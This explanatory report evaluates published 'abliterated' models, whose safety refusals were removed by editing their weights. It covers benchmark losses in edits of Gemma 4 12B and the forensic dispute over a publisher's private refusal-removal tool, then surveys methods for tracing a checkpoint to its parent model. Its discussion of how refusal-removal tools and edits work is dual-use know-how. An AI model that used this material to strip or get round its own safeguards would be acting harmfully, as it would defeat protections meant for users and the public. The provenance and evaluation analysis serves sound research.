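The comparison depends on all twelve models being modified from the same weights, but Google may have released two versions. On the page for *Huihui gemma 4 12B it abliterated*, huihui-ai warns that Google's earliest Gemma 4 12B weights "have issues" and says it has redone its edit and uploaded the new result. Any model edited from the early weights would have inherited their faults.

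This probably doesn't matter for most of the releases. In huihui-ai's, 654 of the 666 tensors match the parent that Abliterlitics used, so huihui-ai probably started from the same version. In OpenYourMind's, only 46 match, so the outlier may have another explanation. If OpenYourMind started from the early weights, some of the 620 differences and some of the lost points could come from Google's faulty upload. Abliterlitics doesn't discuss this possibility. Comparing the release with both official versions would settle the question, if the early one is still available.

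On the same page, huihui-ai also states that it edited only layers 23 to 28, but Abliterlitics found the changes in layers 18 to 23. Both ranges cover six layers, but they are offset by five, and counting from zero instead of one would shift them by only one. The evaluator may have tested a different upload, or the page may be wrong. Either way, a researcher who relied on the page to study particular layers would have examined mostly the wrong ones.

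### A page that claimed no loss

The release with the largest MMLU-Pro loss among the nine named methods lost 10.8 points, but its page reports no loss. Interfaze's directory copy of that page, *Gemma 4 12B OBLITERATED*, lists 46 correct answers out of 70 for both the parent and the edited model.

Seventy questions are too few to support the claim. At this level of accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 16 points if their answers are independent. The margin is somewhat smaller when both models answer the same questions, but the test could still miss a ten-point loss.

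The page also describes a larger comparison on 500 questions, with a z-score of −1.475, and concludes "parity confirmed at p < 0.05". The result does not show parity, because a z-score of that size gives a p-value of about 0.14, which means only that the test failed to detect a difference. With 500 questions, that corresponds to a gap of four or five points. If the minus sign means that the edited model did worse, the editor's data suggest a loss, and a true loss of ten points would be just inside the 95% confidence interval.

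The two sources scored the test differently. The parent got 65.7% on the page and 50.0% in Abliterlitics' run, so the 10.8 points are not an exact correction of the editor's figure of zero, but they are the better estimate because they come from the full benchmark.

### Unfinished answers

Gemma 4 12B can reason in writing before it answers. Sometimes the reasoning loops until the model reaches its length limit without answering. How these cases are scored can change the verdict on an edit.

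Abliterlitics used the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K and reported two scores. The overall score counts unfinished answers as wrong, and the other excludes them.

| Model | Unfinished | Overall score | Score on finished problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 100 | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| huihui-ai's release | 317 | 66.9% | 88.0% |
| OpenYourMind's release | 504 | 53.1% | 86.0% |

huihui-ai's release scored 15.1 points below the parent overall, but only 0.7 points below it on the problems it finished. Even OpenYourMind's release, the outlier on MMLU-Pro, was only 2.7 points below the parent on the problems it finished. Abliterlitics concludes that the edits left mathematical ability almost intact and made the models more likely to get stuck.

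That is probably right in outline, but the second score is too generous to a model that fails to finish hard problems, because it leaves those problems out. Suppose that huihui-ai's release failed to finish the same 100 problems as the parent and 217 more, and that the parent had solved 60% of those 217. On the remaining 1,002 problems, the parent would then score about 95%, and the modified model's 88.0% would be a real loss of seven points. Scoring both models only on problems that both finished would remove this bias, but that requires the individual answers, not just the published totals.

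The overall score is more relevant to a user, who gets no answer in either case. A researcher who wants to know what the edit did needs both scores, because they measure different things.

The test set-up alone can also cause unfinished answers. In an early run, 92% of the arithmetic responses were empty. Worked examples in the prompt had sent the model into loops, and a rule for ending answers had cut off its reasoning. Abliterlitics removed both and started again.

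Rules about answer format have a similar effect. In the comparison of smaller models, Abliterlitics scored arithmetic once with a strict rule, which accepts only answers in a set format, and once with a lenient rule, which takes the last number in the response. One release, whose editor had combined abliteration with fine-tuning, scored 60.4% under the strict rule and 81.0% under the lenient one. The parent's two scores were a point apart, so the release's loss was about 27 points under the strict rule and about 7 under the lenient one.

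Abliterlitics scored MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, without letting it reason in writing first. It estimates that this method puts scores about 25 points below those that Google publishes. It scored all the models this way, so the changes are comparable with each other. But OpenYourMind's 22.4-point loss is for answers given without reasoning, and might be smaller or larger if the model could reason first.

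### Adapters that disappeared when merged

Both adapters come from one editor, Ilya626, who supplies them already merged into the parent's weights. Merging makes a model easier to run because the user needs only one set of files, but in this case it also erased most of the edit.

The merged files use the 16-bit BF16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078, so if an adapter should raise a weight from 1 to 1.0008, the result is rounded back to 1. Abliterlitics estimates that the intended changes were roughly ten times smaller than the gap between neighboring BF16 values. Most weights therefore returned to their original values, while a few jumped by a whole step, more than the editor intended. Measured by squared size, between 23% and 37% of the remaining changes was rounding noise.

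Abliterlitics concludes that the merged files must behave almost like the parent. It therefore tested the adapters separately, at 32-bit precision, alongside the unmodified parent, and the table above shows those results. Someone who downloads a merged file gets a different model from the one tested, even though the name and the editor are the same.

A routine check of the files would not reveal the problem. The merged checkpoints differ from the parent in 211 tensors, the number the adapter targets, and their hashes differ too, as they would after a successful edit. A researcher who then found no side effects might credit the editor's method, even though most of the edit was missing.

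Abliterlitics recommends doing such merges at 32-bit precision and converting the result when saving. This would avoid errors in the calculation, but it would not preserve the edit if the file is still saved in BF16, because saving would apply the same rounding. Publishing the adapter separately or saving the merged model at higher precision would preserve the edit.

### Did the gentle edits simply do less?

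Some of the nine named edits had very small side effects. They may have used better methods, or they may have removed less refusal. If they removed less refusal, comparing their losses with those of a more thorough edit would be unfair. Young (2025) therefore recommends that future comparisons match the tools on how much refusal they leave.

The Gemma figures give the idea some support. Among the nine releases, the rank correlation between how much refusal an edit removed and how many points the model lost is 0.53 on TruthfulQA and 0.26 on MMLU-Pro, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. With only nine releases, chance could produce either figure. Without the release that lost 10.8 points on MMLU-Pro, the TruthfulQA correlation rises to 0.83, which chance would rarely produce. However, leaving out a case that doesn't fit after seeing the results always makes a pattern look stronger.

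Thoroughness does not seem to explain the outlier, OpenYourMind's edit. By Abliterlitics' measure, that edit left more refusal in place than seven of the nine, yet it did the most damage on both tests. If thoroughness were the main cause of damage, it should have been one of the least damaging.

However, that measure relies on a single AI judge, GLM-5.2, which read every response to 400 harmful requests and counted responses that looped without producing usable content as refusals. OpenYourMind's release gave no final answer to 126 of the 400, so some of its apparent refusals may be breakdowns. If so, the edit removed more refusal than the figure suggests. The same problem affects every damaged model, and it would make the link between thoroughness and side effects look weaker than it is. A simple count of refusal phrases differed from the judge's results by up to 13 points, in both directions,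 so there is no obvious alternative measure.

The two adapters are a cleaner comparison because one editor trained both by the same method and meant one of them to keep most refusals. This narrower adapter lost 1.6 points on TruthfulQA and 0.1 on MMLU-Pro, while the broader one lost 3.6 and 1.8. These differences are in the direction the rival explanation predicts. But on GPQA the broader adapter gained 2.5 points and the narrower one lost 1.5, and differences this small could be chance.

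There is also evidence that refusal can be removed thoroughly with little loss in benchmark scores. In the November 2026 study, Young tested eight public releases beside his own edits of the same parents. Four of the releases refused less than the best of his edits, and their average scores on five benchmarks were within one point of their parents'. Their word probabilities had moved further from the parents', so something the benchmarks did not measure may also have changed.

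A direct test would apply one documented method to one parent model at several strengths. If the losses rose steadily as refusal fell, the gentle releases in the Gemma comparison would deserve less credit than their scores suggest. A researcher could then compare methods by their losses at a chosen level of refusal.

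## A private method traced through recovered software

Abliterlitics could measure how OpenYourMind's private method had changed Gemma's weights, but it could not identify the method. In April 2026, DreamFast, the account behind Abliterlitics, published *reaper-abliteration analysis*, which tried to identify another publisher's private method from recovered software. DreamFast had recovered deleted software packages that it linked to HauhauCS, a popular publisher of uncensored models. It argued that the software was an unacknowledged copy of Heretic, the public tool that several of the Gemma editors had used. The code almost certainly derives from Heretic, but it is much less certain that HauhauCS used it to make the published models.

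### The account and its accusers

By DreamFast's count, HauhauCS had 22 models with more than 5 million combined downloads a month. One of them, an edit of Qwen3.5-9B, had 1.1 million. On the model's page, *Qwen3.5-9B-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive*, HauhauCS promises "zero capability loss" but gives no benchmark results and does not explain the edit.

Users asked HauhauCS about its methods or evidence at least five times between January and April 2026. In March it told one user that it was not sharing its methodology "for now", and another that it used "my own private methods and tools". It had also said on Reddit that it used different approaches for different architectures. HauhauCS does not seem to have replied publicly to the accusation, so these earlier remarks are the closest thing to a response.

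The accusers are not neutral. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, is both the alleged victim and a main witness, since DreamFast showed him the recovered code and published his verdict on it. DreamFast releases models made with Heretic, such as *qwen3-8b-heretic*, so it has some stake in the tool's reputation. HauhauCS also has a stake, because its large audience believes its technique is better than the public ones.

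### Four claims in one argument

DreamFast's argument depends on four claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recovered packages are authentic | Hashes match the files on the original download server | High for six of eight versions |
| Their code derives from Heretic | Shared names, structure and text | High |
| HauhauCS published the tool | Its name in the copyright notices and package metadata | Fairly high |
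| HauhauCS made its models with the tool | Release dates and patterns in the weights | Moderate for one model, low for the rest |

Someone published eight known versions of the package, reaper-abliteration, between 8 February and 14 March 2026 on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and later deleted them. PyPI's download server still held some of the files, and DreamFast retrieved six versions and published their hashes. Anyone could check these hashes against the server's copies while those lasted. A match shows that DreamFast did not alter the files, but not who wrote them. DreamFast reconstructed the last version from the file viewer of Socket.dev, a software-security service, so the hash it gives for that version identifies only the reconstruction. The first version is still missing.

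The case for derivation is strong because so many of the similarities are arbitrary. Any two projects might have files named "config" and "utils", but two programmers are much less likely to independently write lists of refusal phrases that share 30 of 32 entries, including the same cut-off words. One comment in Reaper also paraphrases an explanation in Heretic that links to a discussion in Heretic's public records, which suggests that the copying went from Heretic to Reaper. Weidmann says "with certainty" that the package came from his code. He has an interest in that conclusion, but readers can compare the two programs themselves.

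Some of DreamFast's supporting points are weaker. According to a comment in Reaper, its author arranged one list so that it would not match "any fork" line for line. A fork is a project built from a copy of another project's code. DreamFast takes the comment as a sign of concealment, but the wording does not identify Heretic. DreamFast also estimates that about 60% of Reaper is Heretic's core, but does not explain the calculation. By DreamFast's own counts, Reaper has almost 8,000 lines and Heretic only about 2,750, so 60% can't be the share of Reaper's lines copied unchanged.

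Weidmann and DreamFast allege plagiarism and a breach of Heretic's licence because the recovered packages carry a non-commercial licence and HauhauCS's name in place of Weidmann's. Heretic is free software under the GNU Affero General Public License, which allows anyone to modify and share the code, so derivation alone would not be plagiarism. People who share a modified version must keep the copyright notices, identify it as modified and use the same licence. The allegations concern only the software, since DreamFast accepts that the licence does not extend to the model weights Heretic produces.

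HauhauCS's name appears in the package's copyright notices, and its Discord server is called "reaper studios". Whoever uploads a package writes its metadata, so an impersonator could have used the name, but that would be an elaborate hoax involving eight versions over five weeks. The later deletion doesn't show who removed the code or why, though DreamFast treats it as an attempt to hide the code.

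### Did HauhauCS use the tool on its models?

DreamFast found no public statement by HauhauCS about using Reaper, and writes that "we have assumed this is the same tool used", partly because new versions of the package appeared while HauhauCS was releasing models. But the dates do not fit closely. Qwen3.5's architecture came out on 2 March, and by 6 March a user was asking about the method on the page of HauhauCS's 9B version. The newest public version of Reaper was then almost a month old, and the update with components for Qwen3.5's type of attention came out on 9 March. HauhauCS may have used an unpublished version, but in that case the recovered code is not exactly the code that made the model.

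HauhauCS must also have used software that is not in the recovered packages. The account advertises compressed files in a custom format, and DreamFast found no code in the packages for making them. DreamFast argues that the format is less original than HauhauCS suggests, which may be true.

Other pages leave out the word "assumed". FriendliAI's comparisons of modified Qwen models are copies of DreamFast's model cards, which state as fact that HauhauCS uses Reaper. Summaries of DreamFast's work do the same, including Featherless' *Qwen3.6-27B-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive-Safetensor-Benchmark* (2026) and Techyon's *Abliteration Forensics on Qwen3.6-27B*. All three sites took the claim from DreamFast, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

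DreamFast's model card for the 2B model, as copied by FriendliAI, contains a detail that favours HauhauCS. It describes code in Reaper that tests which parts of Qwen3.5's mixed architecture it can edit. This conflicts with DreamFast's main analysis, which says that Reaper has no logic for particular architectures beyond what Heretic provides, a claim that would undermine HauhauCS's remark about different approaches.

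### What the weights add

The best evidence about an actual model comes from Qwen3-4B. DreamFast's card on FriendliAI compares HauhauCS's edit with a version Weidmann had published and with four new edits DreamFast made with Heretic. The comparison covers the 57 tensors that Weidmann's version changed, and scores the similarity of the changes from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction).

| Heretic edit | Median similarity to HauhauCS's edit | Tensors above 0.9 |
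|---|---|---|
| Weidmann's published version | 0.966 | 50 |
| New edit 1 | 0.058 | 0 |
| New edit 2 | 0.826 | 0 |
| New edit 3 | 0.825 | 0 |
| New edit 4 | 0.465 | 0 |

DreamFast considers it 60–65% likely that HauhauCS started from Weidmann's published weights, and over 80% likely that there was some kind of derivation from Heretic. These figures are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. DreamFast also reports that Weidmann's edits explain 93% of the variance in HauhauCS's, but this is hardly separate evidence from the similarity of 0.966, because the share of variance explained in a simple fit through zero is the square of the similarity (0.966² = 0.933).

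Starting from someone's published weights is also different from running the recovered software. If HauhauCS started from published weights, the close match is weak evidence of which program it used afterwards.

All 57 tensors in Weidmann's version differ from the official parent's, but seven of them are almost identical to the parent's in HauhauCS's version. This makes direct copying less plausible, because HauhauCS would have had to undo seven of Weidmann's changes or copy only the other 50.

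Alternatively, two separate edits may have turned out nearly the same. DreamFast considers this hard to reconcile with the gap between 0.966 and the scores of its new edits. But some of its Heretic runs matched each other at 0.9995, so separate runs can produce almost identical edits without anyone copying weights. Four new runs are too few to rule out that another would have come close to Weidmann's version. Likewise, huihui-ai's edit of Qwen3.5-9B almost perfectly matched an edit made with Heretic, not HauhauCS's edit.

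Either way, HauhauCS's Qwen3-4B edit probably has some connection with Heretic, through the software or through the weights. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for Qwen3.5-2B. DreamFast's card gives a median similarity of only 0.076 between HauhauCS's real edits of that model and those in a Heretic release, while HauhauCS's similarity to huihui-ai's edit is 0.583. The low figure doesn't rule out Heretic-derived code, because one of the new Heretic edits of Qwen3-4B was just as unlike HauhauCS's. Automated tests may detect that a model's refusals have been removed, but identifying the tool used is harder.

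### Changes that come from file conversion

HauhauCS distributes its models as GGUF files, which DreamFast had to convert to another format before comparing their weights with those of the parent models. Conversion can alter weights that the editor never changed.

In HauhauCS's Qwen3-4B, 253 of the 398 tensors differ from the parent's, but only about 50 contain real edits. The changes in the other 203 are at least 500 times smaller than DreamFast's threshold for a real edit. Including them lowers the average change to 0.61% and makes the edit look broad and gentle. Without them, the edit is narrow, and its changes of about 2–3.5% are similar in size to those in Weidmann's version.

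The card attributes the 203 small changes either to noise from saving the file or to HauhauCS merging an adapter that had barely altered most of the tensors it covered. Only the second explanation would be a clue to the method. In support of it, DreamFast points out that a common adapter configuration would cover exactly 253 tensors. But those 253 are all of the model's large matrices, and the 145 unchanged tensors are all small normalisation vectors, so a conversion that slightly altered every matrix and left the vectors alone would produce the same count.

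A researcher could test this by running the official parent model through the same conversion. Nobody has edited that model, so any changes would have to come from the conversion. If the same 203 tensors changed by similar amounts, the adapter explanation would be unnecessary.

Conversion can also create false evidence of copying. In Qwen3.5-2B, 18 tensors changed identically in HauhauCS's version and the Heretic release. DreamFast attributes these matches to rounding when the files were saved and excludes them from its counts. They make up half of the 36 tensors that both versions changed, so including them would make the edits appear to overlap far more than they do.

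The problem is worse when the only available file is heavily compressed. DreamFast recovered the weights of HauhauCS's Qwen3.6-27B from an 8-bit file. According to AI-Radar's *Introduction to LLM Abliteration Techniques*, that version had 4.4 to 6.4 times as many changed tensors as any other in the comparison, partly because of the compression. Testing the parent in the same way would be difficult because HauhauCS has not published the settings for its custom format.

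### Checking the stated figures

Some claims on model pages can be tested without knowing the editor's method. The page for a Heretic edit of Qwen3.5-2B by the account coder3101 gives a KL divergence of 0.0243 from the parent. DreamFast measured 0.0266, which is 9.5% higher. For Weidmann's edit of Qwen3-4B, the stated figure was 0.3021 and DreamFast measured 0.310, which is 2.6% higher. In absolute terms, the first gap is smaller (0.0023 compared with 0.0079). Differences in hardware and software could account for both gaps, so the stated figures seem reasonably accurate.

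Someone checking a release can also misidentify its method. DreamFast's card says that coder3101 used Heretic's default method, but Featherless' *Qwen3.5-2B-heretic* (2026), a summary of the release's own page, names a different option. DreamFast could therefore measure the release's KL divergence correctly but list the result under the wrong method.

HauhauCS's pages contain no KL figures, but HauhauCS claimed on Reddit that its edits tended to have roughly 10% of the KL divergence of a Heretic edit. DreamFast compared HauhauCS and Heretic edits of five parent models and found that HauhauCS's KL divergence was between 52% and 76% of Heretic's on three of them, and about four times Heretic's on the other two. Measurement differences of a few per cent are too small to reconcile these results with the claim. Other Heretic edits would have given different ratios, because the tool's results vary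 from run to run. That variation also weakens DreamFast's inference that HauhauCS must have used a different mix of techniques on each model.

The claim of "zero capability loss" is also false. HauhauCS's versions of Qwen3.5-27B and 9B each lost about 8 points on TruthfulQA, and DreamFast found smaller losses on HauhauCS's other models. A Japanese tester, shinao39, separately found clear differences between the 9B version and its parent on TruthfulQA and MMLU. DreamFast cites this result as independent support for its findings, but it supports only the finding about performance, not the one about who wrote the software.

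The losses vary, and some are smaller than they first appear. On Qwen3.5-2B, HauhauCS's version scored slightly above the parent on MMLU and arithmetic. In another of DreamFast's comparisons, as copied by FriendliAI, a HauhauCS model appeared to lose 6.75% on arithmetic, but the gap shrank to 0.88% when DreamFast excluded empty answers. These results all compare a release with its parent, so they don't depend on whether HauhauCS used Reaper.

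Heretic's developers have since made this kind of tracing less necessary for their users. AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026) reports that the version released in May can save a record of the software, graphics card and drivers used for an edit, so that someone else can rebuild an identical model. In the announcement, Weidmann also complained of an unnamed competitor's "plagiarized fork". Publishing the record is optional, but some model editors do it. For example, the page for avi686's *Qwen3-14B-heretic* gives the version of Heretic and the settings, and directs readers to the files for reproducing the edit.

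## Establishing which model a checkpoint came from

DreamFast could tell from the names of HauhauCS's releases which official models to compare them with. Many releases don't identify a parent model, and an uploader can name the wrong one. A researcher then needs other evidence, and the available kinds differ in what they establish and how reliable they are.

| Evidence, strongest first | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
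|---|---|---|
| Hash signed by the publisher | The files are the ones that the holder of a particular key signed | How the signer made them |
| Unsigned hash | Two files are identical | Who made them, and how |
| Comparison of weights | Two models share inherited weights | Which came first, and sometimes which close relative is the parent |
| Statistical test on outputs | A release behaves more like one candidate than like unrelated models | Whether it inherited the behaviour or learned it separately |
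| Uploader's statement | What the uploader chose to declare | Whether the statement is true |

Hashes and signatures rank highest because they identify a file with almost no room for error, but they don't show which model the file was derived from. For a modified release, comparing weights usually provides the best evidence available.

### Hashes and signatures

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not how either was made. It can establish parentage only if someone else can repeat the edit from a detailed record, such as the optional one in recent versions of Heretic. An exact match between the result and the release would then confirm both the parent and the method.

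An unsigned hash is only as reliable as the page it comes from, because someone who replaces a model file may be able to replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher lists the release's files with their hashes, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The list can include the configuration files and tokenizer as well as the weights, and the check would fail if any listed file were later changed.

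The signature does not establish who holds the key, because the standard accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. A researcher therefore has to know from another source that a key belongs to, for example, Google. Alternatively, the publisher can sign with Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account with an identity provider.

Model signing is still fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two model-hosting sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had integrated the standard by July. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labels the software "alpha".

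The 2025 specification covers the identity of files but leaves most information about where they came from for later. Maruseac and colleagues planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) to add details such as training data and hardware. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which its board approved that September, discusses tamper-proof records of this kind. A signed record would stop other people from altering an editor's account of the parent model, but the editor could still sign a false account.

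### Comparing weights

A direct weight edit can leave most of a model untouched, as huihui-ai's edit of Gemma 4 12B did. Separately trained models would not share hundreds of identical tensors by chance, so finding that many in a checkpoint and its suspected parent is very strong evidence that the parent is correct, even though the hashes of the complete files differ.

Fine-tuning and quantisation can change nearly every weight slightly, so researchers need to measure similarity instead of looking for exact matches. A simple measure treats each model's weights as one long vector and compares the directions of the two vectors. Someone can defeat it by reordering the units inside a layer, which doesn't change the model's behaviour if each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models,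 and the simple measure lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

Their own method multiplies together the matrices that lead into and out of each block's hidden units. The order of the units cancels out in the product. They then remove a component that training produces even in unrelated models:

$$R = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}})}{d}\,I$$

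Here *W*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ are the two matrices, *d* is the model's width, *I* is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The remainder, *R*, is specific to a model and its relatives. The final score is the average similarity between the two models' remainders. It is close to 1 for near relatives and 0 for unrelated models.

When compared with Llama-2 7B, Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tune by another group, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven separately trained models with the same architecture all scored 0.0004 or less. With only seven such models, the method's formal guarantee would only limit the chance of a false match to one in eight, but the large gap between their scores and those of the derived models is much more convincing than that figure.

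The score is the same in whichever order the two models are compared, so it can't show which descended from the other, though release dates often can. The score also can't easily distinguish a parent from a grandparent, since an edited copy of the Llama-2 chat model would probably score close to 1 against both the chat model and the base model.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a public tool, does this kind of check by sampling the same positions in every model, so it reads 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 GB. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose developers had documented the parent, so that the correct answers did not depend on Hugging Face's unverified tags. It identified the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 scored models and produced no false positives in 107 unrelated pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, 107 of them could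 only rule out false-positive rates above about 3%.

The tool also reads compressed GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. A researcher could therefore trace an unlabelled copy like Chloe's to an official model even after every hash in the chain had changed.

### Testing outputs against unrelated models

Some services run modified models under invented names and never release the files. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' answers:

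1. Several language models write unfinished sentences without an obvious next word, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".
2. The release, the suspected parent and a group of unrelated "control" models each continue every sentence by one token.
3. The researcher calculates how often the release and the suspected parent choose the same token, then does the same for the release and each control.
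4. A z-test compares the suspected parent's agreement rate with each control's. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the suspected parent did not really agree with the release more often than the control did.
5. The Holm–Bonferroni correction sets stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests. With *m* controls, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/*m*, the next no higher than 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test identifies a parent only if every p-value passes.

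The following numbers are invented, for a test with 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Agreement with the release | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected parent | 52% | | |
| Control A | 33% | Below 0.000001 | 0.0167 |
| Control B | 41% | Below 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 48% | 0.037 | 0.05 |

All three comparisons pass, so the test identifies the suspected parent as the real one. If we add control D, which also agrees with the release 48% of the time, two comparisons have p-values of 0.037. One of them has to meet a threshold of 0.025, and neither does, so the test identifies no parent. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, both p-values would fall to about 0.001, and the test would identify the suspected parent again.

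Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections totalling more than 600 models, each with up to about 4 billion parameters. They did not specify a suspected parent, so the test had to choose from all the original models in a collection. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models (recall).

In the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts help detect weak similarities, some of which come from similar training rather than descent.

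The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the collection of larger general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied collection. If the suspected parent is a coding model and none of the controls are, ordinary similarity between coding models can be mistaken for inheritance.

Precision was close to 100% when the researchers gave the test one suspected parent to confirm or reject. However, they chose the wrong parents at random, and an unrelated model is much easier to reject than a close sibling of the real parent. They identified the real parents of the larger models from uploaders' tags, and for the smaller models they also used names, descriptions and similar weights. Some of these labels may be wrong, so the test's answers may sometimes have been marked correct or incorrect by mistake.

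*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests of whether one model was trained independently of another. The tests require at least a partial record of the order in which the original model was trained on its data, which many developers would be reluctant to disclose.

### Returning several possible ancestors

Nikolić's test identifies at most one parent, but a model can have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of models, meant to include every true ancestor on the candidate list with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

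The method first measures how far each candidate's answers are from the release's. To check whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest, it repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates and counts how often a shuffle produces an equally extreme result. If the closest candidate stands out, the method adds it to the set and repeats the check on the remaining candidates until none stands out. An empty set suggests that the list contains no ancestor.

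Qiu and colleagues built their tests from 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using about 100,000 prompts. When a list of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set their method returned included both in 96% of cases and had an average of 2.1 members. On lists with no true parent, older methods that checked each candidate separately wrongly identified a parent more often as the lists grew longer. The new method stayed accurate because it evaluates the candidates together.

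The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the stated aim. The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the release. In a chain of fine-tunes, a parent is normally closer than a grandparent, so the proof covers the parent but not necessarily the grandparent. The 96% figure is good experimental evidence that the method often finds both. The guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large. No method of this kind can return an ancestor missing from the list of candidates.

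The shuffling treats all unrelated candidates as about equally far from the release. A sibling of the true parent is closer, so the method may add it to the set. For a researcher, this is still better than a confident wrong answer, because a set of three siblings shows that the evidence does not identify a single parent.

### Looking for inherited mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to identify which model a checkpoint came from. It groups the questions by the answer option a model chooses, and calls these groups decision regions. A derived model tends to keep its parent's regions, even if it words its answers differently.

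The most useful questions are those the suspected parent gets wrong in an unusual way. The method starts with 3,000 MMLU questions and keeps those where the parent prefers the same wrong option when the options are reordered. It favours questions where this preference is strong and an unrelated model rarely shares it. The final test has 40 questions, each asked with the options in four orders, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's choice.

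In one example, the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B matched its parent's choices on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B matched them on 21. On the selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

The main experiment covered 56 checkpoints and 770 pairs, 98 of them related. *Stemma* achieved an AUC of 0.967. This is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 would be chance. With the threshold set to allow false positives in at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs. At a 1% error rate, someone who compared a release with 100 unrelated official models would expect about one false match.

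Nikolić's test had an AUC of only 0.556 in the same experiment. Each model received prompts in its usual format, so many pretrained models received plain text while their chat versions received the same text in a chat template. When every model received plain text, Nikolić's test scored 0.988 and *Stemma* 0.965, although *Stemma* still detected more related pairs at the 1% limit (89.8% compared with 81.6%). Zhang and colleagues didn't test Nikolić's full method, because they used its agreement rate without the comparison with controls. Their results still show that a difference in prompt format can hide a real relationship, much as a faulty template can create a false difference between a parent and its modified version.

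*Stemma* identifies a model's family rather than its exact parent. In the experiment, any two models in the same group counted as related, including two separate fine-tunes of one original. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on a score alone and recommend considering it alongside documentation, development records and other technical evidence.

### Merges, long chains and siblings

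Tracing a merged model's origin means identifying its parents and their proportions. Most common merging methods produce weights that are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the proportions from samples. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published recipe of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their tool still classified the result as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar.

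The answer also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when Monarch-7B was on the list, the tool gave it a weight of 1.000. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool spread the weight among them and gave one grandparent 0.44. Nobody had made the model by mixing those ancestors in those proportions, although the weights looked like a recipe.

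Each round of fine-tuning weakens the evidence of a checkpoint's origin. Qiu and colleagues found that models resembled their parents more than their grandparents, and that agreement on the next token faded faster than similarity of meaning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 7% of downloads go to models with at least two rounds of derivation. Structural changes can prevent a match altogether. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, while its parent has 32, and *modelDNA* found no match for it.

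Sibling models can look like parent and child. In Nikolić's collection of small models, the large and medium versions of GPT-2 chose the same token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33%, although neither descends from the other. Weights can be ambiguous too. A fine-tuned model's weights may match those of Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.3 almost equally well, in which case *modelDNA* reports a tie. Even official models that look separate can share weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) traced parts of Llama 3.2 3B to the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had cut down to create it.

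If a release was made by editing weights directly, exact tensor matches can often identify its parent. When two sibling models are candidates and the release shares 650 identical tensors with one but only 50 with the other, the first is almost certainly the parent. Fine-tuning throughout the model may leave no exact matches.

### The right parent with an unknown edit

All of these tests must tolerate changes to a model in order to recognise a modified release, so they reveal little about what the changes were. *modelDNA* correctly identified the parent of one Nous-Hermes model but misclassified the model as a quantised copy, because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little (similarity 0.9998). In files compressed to 4 bits or fewer, the tool cannot reliably distinguish a light fine-tune from a compressed copy of the parent.

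The *Stemma* experiment included one abliterated model, mlabonne's edit of Qwen3 1.7B, and listed it as a fine-tune, in the same group as a medical adapter and an official quantised copy. Correctly tracing an unlabelled model to Qwen3 1.7B would therefore not show whether someone had removed its refusals, trained it on medical text or only compressed it.

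## Detecting removed refusal behaviour inside a checkpoint

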